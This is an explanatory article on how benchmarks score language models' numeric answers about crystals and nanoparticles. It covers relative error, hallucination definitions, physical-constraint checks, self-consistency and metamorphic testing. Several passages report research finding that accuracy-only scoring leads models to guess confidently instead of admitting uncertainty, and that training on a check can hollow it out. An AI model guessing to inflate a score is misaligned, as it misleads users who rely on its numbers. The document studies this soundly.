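# Measuring hallucination and inconsistency in language models' numeric answers to scientific questions

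## Numeric scientific answers and the meanings of hallucination

Language models learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and produce new text in reply to a question. People ask them for scientific quantities such as the density of a solid, the energy of a crystal or the angle at which a sample reflects X-rays. Researchers test how reliable these numbers are with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of scoring the replies. Most benchmarks measure how far an answer is from the correct value. Some also test whether the answer is physically possible and consistent with the model's other answers. Their developers argue that these tests reveal failures that average accuracy does not show. Most of the direct evidence comes from materials science, and much of it from one circle of researchers. Mustafa Kurban and Hasan Kurban co-authored the three materials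 benchmarks that supply most of it.

### Scoring one answer

One scientific question with a numeric answer is "What is the density, in grams per cubic centimetre, of a gold particle with a radius of 10 ångströms?" An ångström (Å) is a tenth of a nanometre, so this is a nanoparticle, a cluster so small that a large share of its atoms sit at the surface. The question has a definite answer once someone specifies the crystal. Gold atoms repeat in a regular pattern, and the unit cell is a box that reproduces the whole pattern when stacked in every direction. Gold's unit cell is a cube. *Stress-Testing Multimodal Foundation Models for Crystallographic Reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) uses an edge length of 4.0782 Å to build its test particles. Researchers often give such data to a model as a crystallographic information file (CIF), a text file that lists the cell's edge lengths and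 angles, its symmetry and the positions of its atoms.

Each cubic cell holds four gold atoms in 67.8 Å³. A sphere of radius 10 Å centred on one atom contains 249 atoms, which together weigh 8.14 × 10⁻²⁰ grams, and has a volume of 4.19 × 10⁻²¹ cubic centimetres. Dividing mass by volume gives 19.4 grams per cubic centimetre, close to the 19.3 of bulk gold. The 19.4 figure is the reference value, which a benchmark treats as correct. It depends on the convention for drawing the particle's boundary, since a tighter boundary around the outermost atoms would give a smaller volume and a higher density.

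There is no such shortcut for energies and similar quantities. Their reference values often come from density functional theory (DFT), a method that uses quantum mechanics to calculate a material's energy, the forces on its atoms and its electron density. DFT is approximate, and the computation it requires grows so quickly with size that researchers usually apply it to a unit cell rather than a particle of thousands of atoms. *SCALAR* (Polat, Serpedin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that varies particle size, cuts its particles from crystals with DFT-optimised unit cells and keeps the surface atoms fixed. The surfaces of real nanoparticles do rearrange, so a model that accounted for this would lose points.

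Now suppose a model answers 17.0. The commonest score is the relative error:

relative error = |answer − reference value| / |reference value|

Here the relative error is 2.4 / 19.4, or about 12.4%. Because the units cancel, a benchmark can average relative errors over densities, lengths and atom counts. Mean absolute error averages the distances between answers and reference values without the division. If the model also misses a second density by 0.4, its mean absolute error over the two questions is 1.4 grams per cubic centimetre. This keeps the result in physical units, but large quantities dominate the average. A 10% miss on the volume of a 30 Å sphere adds about 11,300 Å³ to the total error, compared with about 420 Å³ for the 10 Å sphere.

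A few answers can strongly affect either average. In the 2025 experiments, Polat and colleagues tested nine models that accept both images and text. They gave the models worked examples of a crystal at several sizes, then asked about a size they had held back. For gold, the average relative error in density rose from 8.6% at a radius of 9 Å to 17.6% at 10 Å, while the average error in cell volume rose from 12% to 584%. A few extremely large answers can produce a jump like that, so readers cannot tell from the average alone whether one model failed badly or all of them did.

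A right-or-wrong tolerance avoids the problem by counting answers within a set band as correct and all others as incorrect. With a band of 10%, the answer 17.0 is wrong and 19.0 is right. Researchers choose the width of the band, and one study may use two widths. Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, asked models where the peaks fall in X-ray diffraction patterns, which record the angles at which a crystal strongly reflects X-rays. They counted an answer as accurate if it lay within 0.1° of the nearest true peak, but their separate test of physical consistency allowed 0.5°. An answer 0.3° off therefore counts as inaccurate but physically consistent.

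*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem with right-or-wrong scoring. If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. Averaging errors doesn't account for refusals either, because a refusal contains no number to compare with the reference value. The benchmark must either drop the refusal or assign it an arbitrary penalty.

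### What counts as a hallucination

Many researchers would call the answer 17.0 a hallucination, but they would not all mean the same thing. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it referred to output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Once people began asking models questions without a source document, the term increasingly referred to factual errors. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is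 true.

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" in the factual sense, to mean a plausible falsehood. They also note a common alternative, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the two apart. They define factuality as agreement with established facts, and hallucination as disagreement with the model's training data or prompt. In one of their examples, a model with training data up to September 2023 names the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 this answer was false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matched the training data. In another example, the prompt contains a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the model answers "Paris". This answer is true, but they count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt.

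The distinction between hallucination and factual error is hard to apply to calculated numbers. The density of a 249-atom gold sphere may well appear in no training text, which would leave nothing to compare a model's answer of 17.0 with. If the prompt includes a crystal file, the answer contradicts the input in the sense that the file implies 19.4. But finding that contradiction takes the same calculation that produces the reference value, so the test for hallucination becomes the same as a test for factual error.

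Materials benchmarks have also used "hallucination" to mean a number that contradicts physics or the model's other answers. In *SCALAR*, negative densities, volumes outside set bounds and disagreement among repeated answers all count towards the hallucination rate. The framework of Liu and colleagues can accommodate this sense. They hold that every use of the word assumes a reference world, which consists of possible states, possible histories of interaction and rules about which combinations are admissible. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies this idea using fully specified artificial worlds. Physical laws can serve as the rules, but a law may show that two answers cannot both be true without showing which is false.

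The same research group has used more than one definition of hallucination. In the 2025 study, Polat and colleagues gave each number a hallucination score of 0 if its relative error was at most 10%, 0.5 if the error was above 10% but at most 25%, and 1 if the error was larger or the number was zero or negative. For the gold particle, whose reference value is 19.4, four possible answers would score as follows.

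| Answer (g/cm³) | Absolute error | Relative error | Right within 10%? | Hallucination score | Physically possible sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.0 | 0.4 | 2.1% | yes | 0 | yes |
| 17.0 | 2.4 | 12.4% | no | 0.5 | yes |
| 14.0 | 5.4 | 27.8% | no | 1 | yes |
| −19.4 | 38.8 | 200% | no | 1 | no |

For any positive answer, this hallucination score sorts the relative error into three bins, so it can't be used to detect any failure that the individual relative errors don't already show. The fourth row is different because a negative density can be rejected without a reference value. This is a constraint violation, which is an answer or set of answers that a physical law, definition or limit rules out.

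### Three kinds of physical requirement

Some requirements come from laws and definitions. For example, mass must equal density times volume. If a model gives the gold particle a mass of 8.14 × 10⁻²⁰ grams, a volume of 4.19 × 10⁻²¹ cubic centimetres and a density of 17.0 grams per cubic centimetre, at least one of the three answers is false, because the volume and density multiply to 7.12 × 10⁻²⁰ grams. This check detects the error without a reference value. It would have missed the error if the model had lowered the mass to match, because wrong numbers can still satisfy the equation.

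Other requirements set an admissible range. Density cannot be negative, so an answer of −19.4 must be wrong. Ranges are easy to check, but falling within one is weak evidence that an answer is good. A density of 2.0 grams per cubic centimetre is positive but far too low for gold. Sometimes the limit depends on the specific case. Kurban and colleagues describe a model that reads a 100-nanometre scale bar on a microscope image and then reports a feature of 10 micrometres. A 10-micrometre feature is possible in general, but this one would be a hundred times as long as the bar, far too large to fit in an ordinary image.

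Trends constrain how one quantity changes as another varies. A larger particle cut from the same crystal around the same centre contains every atom of the smaller one, so the number of atoms cannot fall as the radius grows. In gold, a particle centred on an atom contains 79 atoms at a radius of 7 Å, then 135, 177 and 249 at 8, 9 and 10 Å. In *SCALAR*, the average over many crystals rises from 377 atoms at 10 Å to 10,152 at 30 Å, almost exactly the 27-fold increase expected when the radius triples. A trend violation occurs when a model's answers move in the wrong direction, such as 249 atoms at 10 Å and 230 at 12 Å.

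Anyone writing such a rule needs to choose the quantity carefully. The densities of those four gold spheres, calculated as mass divided by the volume of the sphere, are 18.0, 20.6, 19.0 and 19.4. They rise, fall and rise again because whole shells of atoms enter at particular radii. A checker, the program that decides whether an answer violates a constraint, would wrongly flag correct answers if it required density to rise steadily with size. Even when a trend is valid, following it is weak evidence that the answers are correct. Atom counts of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would be in the right order but far from the true values.

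This grouping adapts one from a neighbouring field. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, reviewed 212 studies of models that combine data with physical knowledge to detect faults in machinery and predict its wear. They found that the studies used "physical consistency" in three senses: adherence to fundamental laws, conformity with known properties of wear, and admissible values for a model's internal variables, such as a crack length that is never negative. The second sense covers both trends and bounded ranges. Separating these is more useful for language models, because a range applies to a single answer while a trend needs at least two.

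Braun and colleagues also conclude that the field lacks a common metric for the degree of physical consistency, so claims about it remain largely unverifiable. *Physics-informed machine learning for building performance simulation* (2025), a review of models of buildings, reports a similar gap. Most of the studies it covers give accuracy measures such as mean absolute error but do not assess agreement with physics. The review adds that physical consistency might decline in later stages of training while accuracy improves, which is a reason to measure both.

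### Two kinds of self-consistency, and a voting method

Self-consistency means agreement among a model's own answers, whether or not they are true. Researchers test it in different ways, so the term should be split into narrower senses. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly accepted definition and some definitions that contradict each other.

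Repeat agreement is how closely a model's answers match when someone asks it the identical question several times. The answers can differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A reader could tell that at least two of these dates were wrong without knowing the right one. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. For numeric answers, the usual measure is the standard deviation, which *SCALAR* calculates over five queries. The result depends partly on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature may artificially inflate inconsistency.

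Cross-question consistency means that the answers to different but related questions can all be true together. Such questions might cover the mass, volume and density of the gold particle, or its atom count at several radii. The simplest case is a reworded question, where the two answers must be equal for both to be true.

A model can pass one test and fail the other. If it answers 17.0 on every repetition, its repeat agreement is perfect, but its density may still conflict with the mass and volume it gives for the same particle. Its replies may also vary between runs even though the mass, volume and density within each run fit together. A model that passes both tests may still give false numbers, since, as Novikova and colleagues point out, a model may be internally consistent and factually incorrect. A low average error also does not guarantee that the answers fit together.

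"Self-consistency" is also the name of a method for choosing an answer. The user has the model work through the same problem several times and keeps the most common final answer. This majority vote produces a single answer and does not measure agreement. If five runs on the gold particle give 17.0, 17.0, 17.0, 18.8 and 19.4, the vote returns 17.0 and discards the correct reply. It also hides the differences between the replies, so anyone who wants to measure a model's repeat agreement has to record the individual answers before the vote.

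## Why an average error cannot show whether answers fit together

An average error shows the typical size of the errors, but not their direction or which answers they affect. Those details determine whether the answers can all be true together.

### Equal errors, different trends

Suppose a quantity grows with particle size and has true values of 100, 110 and 120 for three particles. Model A answers 110, 121 and 132. Model B answers 110, 99 and 132. Every answer is off by exactly 10%, so the two models have the same average relative error, and their average absolute error is also the same, at 11 units. But model B's answers fall between the smallest particle and the middle one, when they should rise with size as model A's do.

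A rank correlation picks up this difference. It compares only the order of two lists, and equals 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The usual version, Spearman's, for n values without ties is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

The true values have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and model B's answers have ranks 2, 1 and 3. The squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. For model A it is 1. A model C could have the lowest average error of the three and still get the trend backwards.

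| Model | Answers (true values 100, 110, 120) | Average relative error | Average absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 121, 132 | 10% | 11 | 1 |
| B | 110, 99, 132 | 10% | 11 | 0.5 |
| C | 110, 109, 108 | 7.0% | 7.7 | −1 |

Whether errors of a given size can reverse a trend depends on how close together the true values are. Take two neighbouring true values, a and b, with b the larger and both positive, and suppose no answer is off by more than a fraction e. The answer for a can be as high as a(1 + e), and the answer for b can be as low as b(1 − e). The order can therefore reverse only if a(1 + e) is greater than b(1 − e), which means

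b / a < (1 + e) / (1 − e)

When e = 10%, the right-hand side is 1.22. The ratio of 110 to 100 is 1.10, and the ratio of 120 to 100 is 1.20. Both are below 1.22, so model C can reverse the whole list.

Solving for e shows that a reversal requires at least one error larger than (b − a) / (b + a). This threshold is 4.8% for 100 and 110. For gold particles with radii of 9 and 10 Å, which contain 177 and 249 atoms, it is 16.9%. Between 29 and 30 Å the atom count grows by only about 11%, so errors just above 5% can reverse the order. A model with the same accuracy at every size would therefore be more likely to break the trend among the large particles, and the number of trend violations is hard to interpret without knowing how the sizes are spaced.

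By the same formula, if every answer is within 4% of its true value, answers with true values of 100, 110 and 120 will be in the right order. An average error of 4% doesn't guarantee this, because a few answers can be much further off than the average. Even an average error of 1% over 100 answers can come from 99 exact answers and one that is off by 100%.

### Averages over mixed units

Large quantities dominate an average of absolute errors, so when the answers have different units, the choice of unit can change which model scores better. Consider a particle with a volume of 40,000 Å³, a density of 19.4 grams per cubic centimetre and a distance of 2.9 Å between neighbouring atoms. One model misses the volume by 1% and doubles both the density and the distance. Its absolute errors are 400, 19.4 and 2.9, which average 141. Another model gets the density and distance exactly right and misses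 the volume by 5%. Its average is 667, nearly five times as high.

If the benchmark measured volume in cubic nanometres, the two volume errors would be 0.4 and 2. The averages would become 7.6 and 0.7, and the ranking would reverse even though neither model's answers had changed. *SCALAR* (Polat et al.) averages absolute errors over density, volume and neighbour distance in this way. Relative errors do not depend on the choice of unit, but they still cannot separate model A from model B.

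### Accuracy on related questions

Right-or-wrong scoring has a similar limitation. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of related questions and gets 80% right in each position, so that 20 opening questions and 20 follow-ups have wrong answers. If the errors fall in the same 20 pairs, the model gets both answers right in 80 pairs. If they fall in 40 different pairs, it does so in only 60. For an accuracy of p, the share of pairs with two right answers must lie between

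max(0, 2p − 1) and p

These limits are an instance of the Fréchet bounds, which give the lowest and highest possible chance that two events both happen, given the chance of each. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the bounds to study how often two language models accept the same false claim. Its formula for the exact overlap also applies to the question pairs. The chance that both answers are correct is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the accuracy on each question and ρ is the correlation between errors on the two questions. At 80% accuracy this is 64% plus 16% times ρ, and ρ can't be worked out from accuracy alone.

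As the number of related questions grows, the same average accuracy allows a wider range for the share of cases in which all the answers fit together. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests language models on a questionnaire for judging the risk of bias in medical trials. Ten questions per trial have rules that tie them to earlier answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rule on 98.88% of individual questions and followed all ten rules in 88.99% of trials. For Qwen3 32B, the figures were 80.83% and 8.80%. If errors were independent, the models would have followed all ten rules in 89.35% and 11.90% of trials, fairly close to the observed results. But an average of 80.83% over ten questions is compatible with any share of trials from zero to 80.83%, so the average alone is not enough to deduce the 8.80%.

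Two right answers always fit together, and two wrong ones sometimes do too. Suppose each pair of questions asks whether one of two different numbers is smaller than the other, and then whether it is larger. The answers contradict each other only when exactly one of them is wrong. A model with 80% accuracy therefore contradicts itself in 40% of pairs if each error falls in a different pair, but never does if both answers are wrong in every pair that contains an error.

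### A lower bound on error without an answer key

When numeric answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the size of the mismatch sets a minimum for the error. Suppose a model gives an object's mass as 100 grams, its volume as 10 cubic centimetres and its density as 20 grams per cubic centimetre. The volume and density imply a mass of 200 grams, twice the stated figure.

The true values satisfy mass = volume × density, so errors in the three answers must account for this factor of 2. If no answer is too high or too low by more than a factor k, the product of volume and density can be too high by at most k² and the mass too low by at most k, which gives a mismatch of at most k³. Since k³ must be at least 2, k must be at least the cube root of 2, so at least one answer is off by a factor of about 1.26 or more. The mismatch does not guarantee a larger error, because a mass of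 126 grams, a volume of 7.94 cubic centimetres and a density of 15.87 grams per cubic centimetre satisfy the equation, and each of the model's answers differs from the corresponding value by a factor of about 1.26.

The result also applies to relative errors. If e is the largest of the three, (1 + e)² / (1 − e) must be at least 2, so e is at least 23.6%. The average of the three relative errors is at least 16.7%, which is its value when the volume and density are right and the true mass is 200 grams. A benchmark with a 10% tolerance could therefore detect that at least one answer is wrong without any reference values.

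The true values satisfy the constraint, so the model's answers must be at least as far from the truth as they are from the nearest set of numbers that satisfies it. The same reasoning applies to trends. Model B answered 110 and then 99, but the second value should not be lower than the first. The closest pair that meets this condition is 104.5 and 104.5, so at least one answer must be off by 5.5 units or more. The actual errors are 10 and 11, about twice that minimum.

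The converse fails because answers can satisfy a constraint and all be wrong. A gold bar with a volume of 10 cubic centimetres has a mass of about 193 grams and a density of 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre. A model that answers 100 grams, 20 cubic centimetres and 5 grams per cubic centimetre is wrong on all three, but 20 × 5 is 100, so the lower bound is zero. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same asymmetry for experts taking a test. Any disagreement means at least one expert has made a mistake, but when they agree on everything, any score remains possible.

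Gorbett and colleagues measured how many errors escape a check for contradictions. They gave 15 models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same claim with "larger", of which exactly one is true. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one has made what they call a flip, and its answers are as consistent as correct ones. Shared contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The rest involved flips. Gorbett and colleagues also found that a system trained to treat opposite claims consistently rarely contradicts itself, so almost all its remaining errors are flips. A check can therefore become less informative once developers train a model to pass it.

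### Metamorphic testing

Software testers had ways to check programs without an answer key long before language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed running a program on several related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. One example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, the answer is hard to verify directly. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. If the shortest route from x to y passes through v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total. A tester can run the program for these other pairs of points and compare the results with the original answer.

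*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies that connect metamorphic testing with language models. It defines a metamorphic relation as a property that the outputs for related inputs must have if the system is correct. The tester starts with a source input, changes it to produce a follow-up input, and compares the outputs. For the gold particle, the source question could be how many atoms lie within 10 Å of the centre, and the follow-up could be how many lie within 12 Å. The relation is that the second count must not be lower than the first.

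Such tests can find errors that conventional ones miss. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, reports that metamorphic testing uncovered faults that tests on special input values could not in programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe processes such as the flow of heat. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who is winning. But in tests on 200,000 such positions, the ratings for versions of the same board differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

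The program was very strong overall but still produced occasional contradictions. Accuracy and consistency were related, however, since Fluri and colleagues found that stronger versions of the program produced fewer contradictions. Giving it eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. They also tested language models on numeric answers by asking GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast sporting records in successive years. Some of the forecast records got worse over time, which is impossible.

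The largest test of this kind on language models in the literature covers language tasks rather than scientific numbers. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three models and found violations in 18% on average. Comparison with human labels detected more faults, but the metamorphic tests found 11% of the failures that it missed. In one case, GPT-4 answered a question correctly but answered a paraphrase of it differently. It would have passed a test of the original question alone, so the benefit of metamorphic testing comes partly from asking additional questions as well as from comparing the answers.

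The relation used to check the answers must also hold. When Cho and colleagues examined 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were true faults. The rest were false alarms, mostly because such relations do not always hold in ordinary language. An equation such as mass = volume × density is more dependable than the assumption that a paraphrase preserves meaning.

### Lake temperatures

In an early study, *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017) found low errors alongside impossible predictions when they trained small neural networks, not language models, to predict lake temperatures at different depths. For Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota, they used 3,000 temperature measurements, with inputs such as air temperature, wind speed and the day of the year. Water's density depends on its temperature and is greatest at about 4 °C. Denser water sinks, so temperature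 predictions are impossible if they imply that density falls with depth.

They measured accuracy by the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. They also calculated the share of dates on which a model's predictions broke the density rule. This check needs no measured temperatures, so they could apply it at half-metre intervals on thousands of dates.

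| Method, Lake Mille Lacs | Root mean square error | Dates that break the density rule |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulation | 1.69 °C | almost none |
| Neural network | 1.18 °C | about 73% |
| Neural network with the simulation's output as an extra input | below 1.18 °C | about 72% |
| The same, with a training penalty for violations | 0.73 °C | almost none |

Judged by error alone, the plain neural network was better than the simulation, but its predictions were physically impossible on most dates. Giving the network the simulation's output as an input reduced the error further but barely changed how often its predictions were impossible.

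Two details make the contrast less stark. First, the error covered only places with measurements, while the check covered the whole grid. On 2 October 2012, for example, the network with the simulation input came close to all three measured points, but its predicted density fell with depth below 6 metres, where there were no measurements. Because the error and the check cover different sets of predictions, the study does not isolate what an average leaves out about one set. Second, the true values were often very close together. Above 4 °C, the density rule means that temperature must not rise with depth, but in well-mixed water, temperatures half a metre apart are so similar that a tiny error can reverse their order. The 73% figure shows how often the rule failed, but not by how much. A later study of lake temperature, *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying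 Uncertainty* (2019), also reported error and physical inconsistency separately, but allowed a small tolerance of 10⁻⁵ kilograms per cubic metre.

Karpatne and colleagues' training penalty was the average amount by which predicted density fell from one depth to the next. Training a model on a check can make the check less informative, but here the penalty improved physical consistency and also reduced the error against real measurements, from 1.93 to 1.79 °C in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin. Kurban and colleagues built a separate consistency test for language models, which also needs no human labels.

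### Why guessing is a different problem

Accuracy scores also don't distinguish wrong answers from declined ones. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier argument that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. It would score higher than o4-mini if each wrong answer were penalized by one point.

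Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and an error loses L points. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − L(1 − q) points on average, so the model should answer only if q is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%.

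One simple way to reduce errors is to have a model produce two independent responses and abstain if it judges them inconsistent. In tests on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the number of wrong answers but also the number of correct ones, so the models would have scored lower on a benchmark that measured only accuracy.

Penalties for guessing would not distinguish models A and B. Both answer every question, and their errors are the same size, so any penalty based on the size of each error would affect them equally. Only a score that compares several answers at once can detect the difference. Such a score does not discourage guessing, because a model can invent a mass and a volume and then divide them to get a density that fits. It may even favour refusals, since a model that gives only one of the three numbers leaves nothing to compare.

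## Checking single answers against physical limits

The simplest physical tests check each answer on its own. A program can reject a negative density or an efficiency above 100% without a reference value. But some benchmarks compute "physical compliance" by comparing the answer with a reference value, so the score is largely another measure of the answer's error.

### Ten crystals and nine models

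Polat and colleagues (2025) built the xCrysAlloys dataset from ten crystals: silver, gold, lead sulfide, molybdenum disulfide, strontium titanate, methylammonium lead iodide, and oxides of iron, tin, titanium and zinc. They cut spherical particles from each crystal at radii of 7, 8, 9 and 10 Å, which gave 40 particles of 57 to 390 atoms. They drew each particle in ten orientations and paired it with a text record of its properties. They tested nine models, all released by mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-4 Maverick.

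The study's spatial exclusion protocol held back one radius of one crystal. The model received 15 examples, covering the other three radii in five orientations each, and then had to describe the excluded particle from its atomic coordinates. The compositional exclusion protocol held back a whole crystal, leaving the model the other nine to learn from. Both protocols used five orientations of every particle, or 200 test cases per model.

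Under spatial exclusion, the average error in the number of atoms was 25.8% at 7 Å, 15.5% at 8 Å and 10.9% at both 9 and 10 Å. These errors are surprisingly large, because a model given every atom's coordinates only has to count them. They are hallucinations in the strict sense, since the answers contradict the prompt. A checker could detect them by counting the lines of coordinates.

Polat and colleagues also conclude that performance collapses on unfamiliar crystals, with errors thousands of times larger under compositional exclusion. Their averages for each model don't support that figure, because they differ between the two protocols by a factor of only about 3 to 34. Any such ratio is hard to interpret because the protocols cover different quantities. For molybdenum disulfide at 7 Å, the models' errors under spatial exclusion were 9% to 23% for the edges of the box around the particle.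 Under compositional exclusion, their errors were at most 0.04% for the edges of the crystal's unit cell, presumably because they remembered the published values.

### Two scores for one answer

The study's hallucination score covers up to nine quantities: the number of atoms, the volume and three edges of the box around the particle, the density, and the three edges of the primitive cell, which is the smallest unit cell that reproduces the crystal. Each quantity receives a penalty of 0, 0.5 or 1, with thresholds at 10% and 25% relative error:

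hallucination score = sum of penalties / number of quantities checked

The physical-law compliance score uses the same bands in reverse, with 1 point for an error of at most 10%, 0.5 for an error of at most 25% and 0 for anything larger. It covers the density and four ratios of edge lengths, b/a and c/a for the box and the same two for the primitive cell:

compliance score = sum of points / number of quantities checked

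The following table applies both scores to an invented answer about an invented particle.

| Quantity | Reference value | Answer | Relative error | Hallucination penalty | Compliance points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of atoms | 200 | 180 | 10% | 0 | – |
| Volume (Å³) | 8,000 | 9,200 | 15% | 0.5 | – |
| Box edges a and b (Å) | 20 each | 20 each | 0% | 0 each | – |
| Box edge c (Å) | 20 | 23 | 15% | 0.5 | – |
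| Density (g/cm³) | 5.0 | 6.5 | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Three primitive-cell edges (Å) | 4.0 each | 5.6 each | 40% | 1 each | – |
| Box ratio b/a | 1 | 1 | 0% | – | 1 |
| Box ratio c/a | 1 | 1.15 | 15% | – | 0.5 |
| Primitive-cell ratios b/a and c/a | 1 each | 1 each | 0% | – | 1 each |

The penalties total 5 over nine quantities, so the hallucination score is 0.56. The compliance points total 3.5 over five quantities, so the compliance score is 0.70. By these measures, more than half of the answer is hallucinated, but it complies fairly well with physical law.

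The answer is internally inconsistent. If 200 atoms in 8,000 Å³ have a density of 5.0, then 180 similar atoms in 9,200 Å³ have a density of about 3.9, not 6.5. The text records in xCrysAlloys allow this check because Polat and colleagues define density as total mass divided by volume, and volume as the product of the three edges. Neither score tests these relations. A density of 6.5 loses its compliance point only because it is 30% above the reference value, but a density can be that far above the reference without violating any physical law.

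The hallucination score also gives the full penalty to any zero or negative answer, but this rule never changes the result. If the reference value is positive, an answer of zero is off by 100% and a negative answer by more, so both already get the full penalty for exceeding the 25% threshold. A density of −5.0 scores the same as one that is 26% too high. For density, the compliance points always equal 1 minus the hallucination penalty, so the two scores contain the same information.

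The ratios add information because they depend on the direction of the errors as well as their size. Suppose two edges should both be 20 Å and a model answers 22 and 18. Each is off by 10%, so neither incurs a hallucination penalty, but their ratio is 0.82 instead of 1 and earns only half a point. If both edges are 40% too long, however, the ratio is still correct, so the compliance score detects errors in a cell's shape but not in its size.

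A reply with no quantities to check receives the worst possible compliance score, 0, but also the best possible hallucination score, 0. If there is no reply at all, the hallucination score is 1.

### Lead sulfide and the choice of cell

Lead sulfide has the highest hallucination score of the ten crystals, but two crystals with much lower hallucination scores have the same compliance score.

| Crystal | Compliance score | Hallucination score |
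|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Zinc oxide | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Strontium titanate | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Lead sulfide | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Titanium dioxide | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The errors under compositional exclusion explain much of the gap. On average, the models' answers for each of the three edges of lead sulfide's primitive cell were off by about 40%. Each error receives the full penalty, but both ratios are still correct if all three edges are too long by the same factor.

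Polat and colleagues attribute these errors to "inconsistent or arbitrary lattice parameters", but a model that described a different, equally valid cell would also be off by 40% on every edge. Crystallographers usually describe lead sulfide with a cube that holds eight atoms. Polat and colleagues list the cube's edge as 5.9362 Å, but the cell they illustrate holds two atoms, which makes it the primitive cell. Its edges are shorter by a factor of √2, at 4.1975 Å, and meet at 60° instead of 90°. A model that gave the cube would therefore be off by √2 − 1, or 41.4%, on every edge and by 30° on every angle.

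Polat and colleagues do not make this comparison, so the following test is a new calculation using their published averages. If every angle in the replies was either 60° or 90°, the average angle error shows what share of replies used 90°.

| Radius | Average edge error | Average angle error | Implied share of replies with 90° angles | Edge error if all other replies were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
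| 7 Å | 40.6% | 22.3° | 74% | 30.8% |
| 8 Å | 39.8% | 24.0° | 80% | 33.1% |
| 9 Å | 41.2% | 24.75° | 82.5% | 34.2% |
| 10 Å | 40.1% | 24.75° | 82.5% | 34.2% |

The angles fit the explanation closely. An average of 24.0° would result from 32 replies out of 40, and 24.75° from 33 out of 40. Eight models with five orientations each would give 40 replies. The study lists nine models, but part of its discussion refers to eight.

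The edge lengths fit only partly. The average edge error was 40% to 41%, but it would have been 31% to 34% if the remaining replies had described the primitive cell correctly. Most of these replies must have had the wrong edges too, probably because they combined the cube's edge length with the primitive cell's angles. This is a mistake under any convention, because it makes the cell 2.8 times too large for its two atoms.

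Two other crystals support the explanation. Strontium titanate's primitive cell is itself a cube, so the two cells can't be confused, and its average angle errors are below 1°. Silver has the same choice of cells as lead sulfide. At the three smaller radii, its edges are off by 10.5% and its angles by 7.5°. These errors are about a quarter of 41.4% and exactly a quarter of 30°, which would be expected if one reply in four gave the cube. Gold fits less well. Its angle errors suggest that 15% to 20% of replies gave the cube, but its edge errors are 2.1 to 2.7 times what that would produce. Settling the question would require the individual replies.

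Much of lead sulfide's hallucination score therefore probably comes from answers that described the crystal correctly but used a different convention from the benchmark's. The rest includes real errors, such as atom counts that were off by 31% to 59%.

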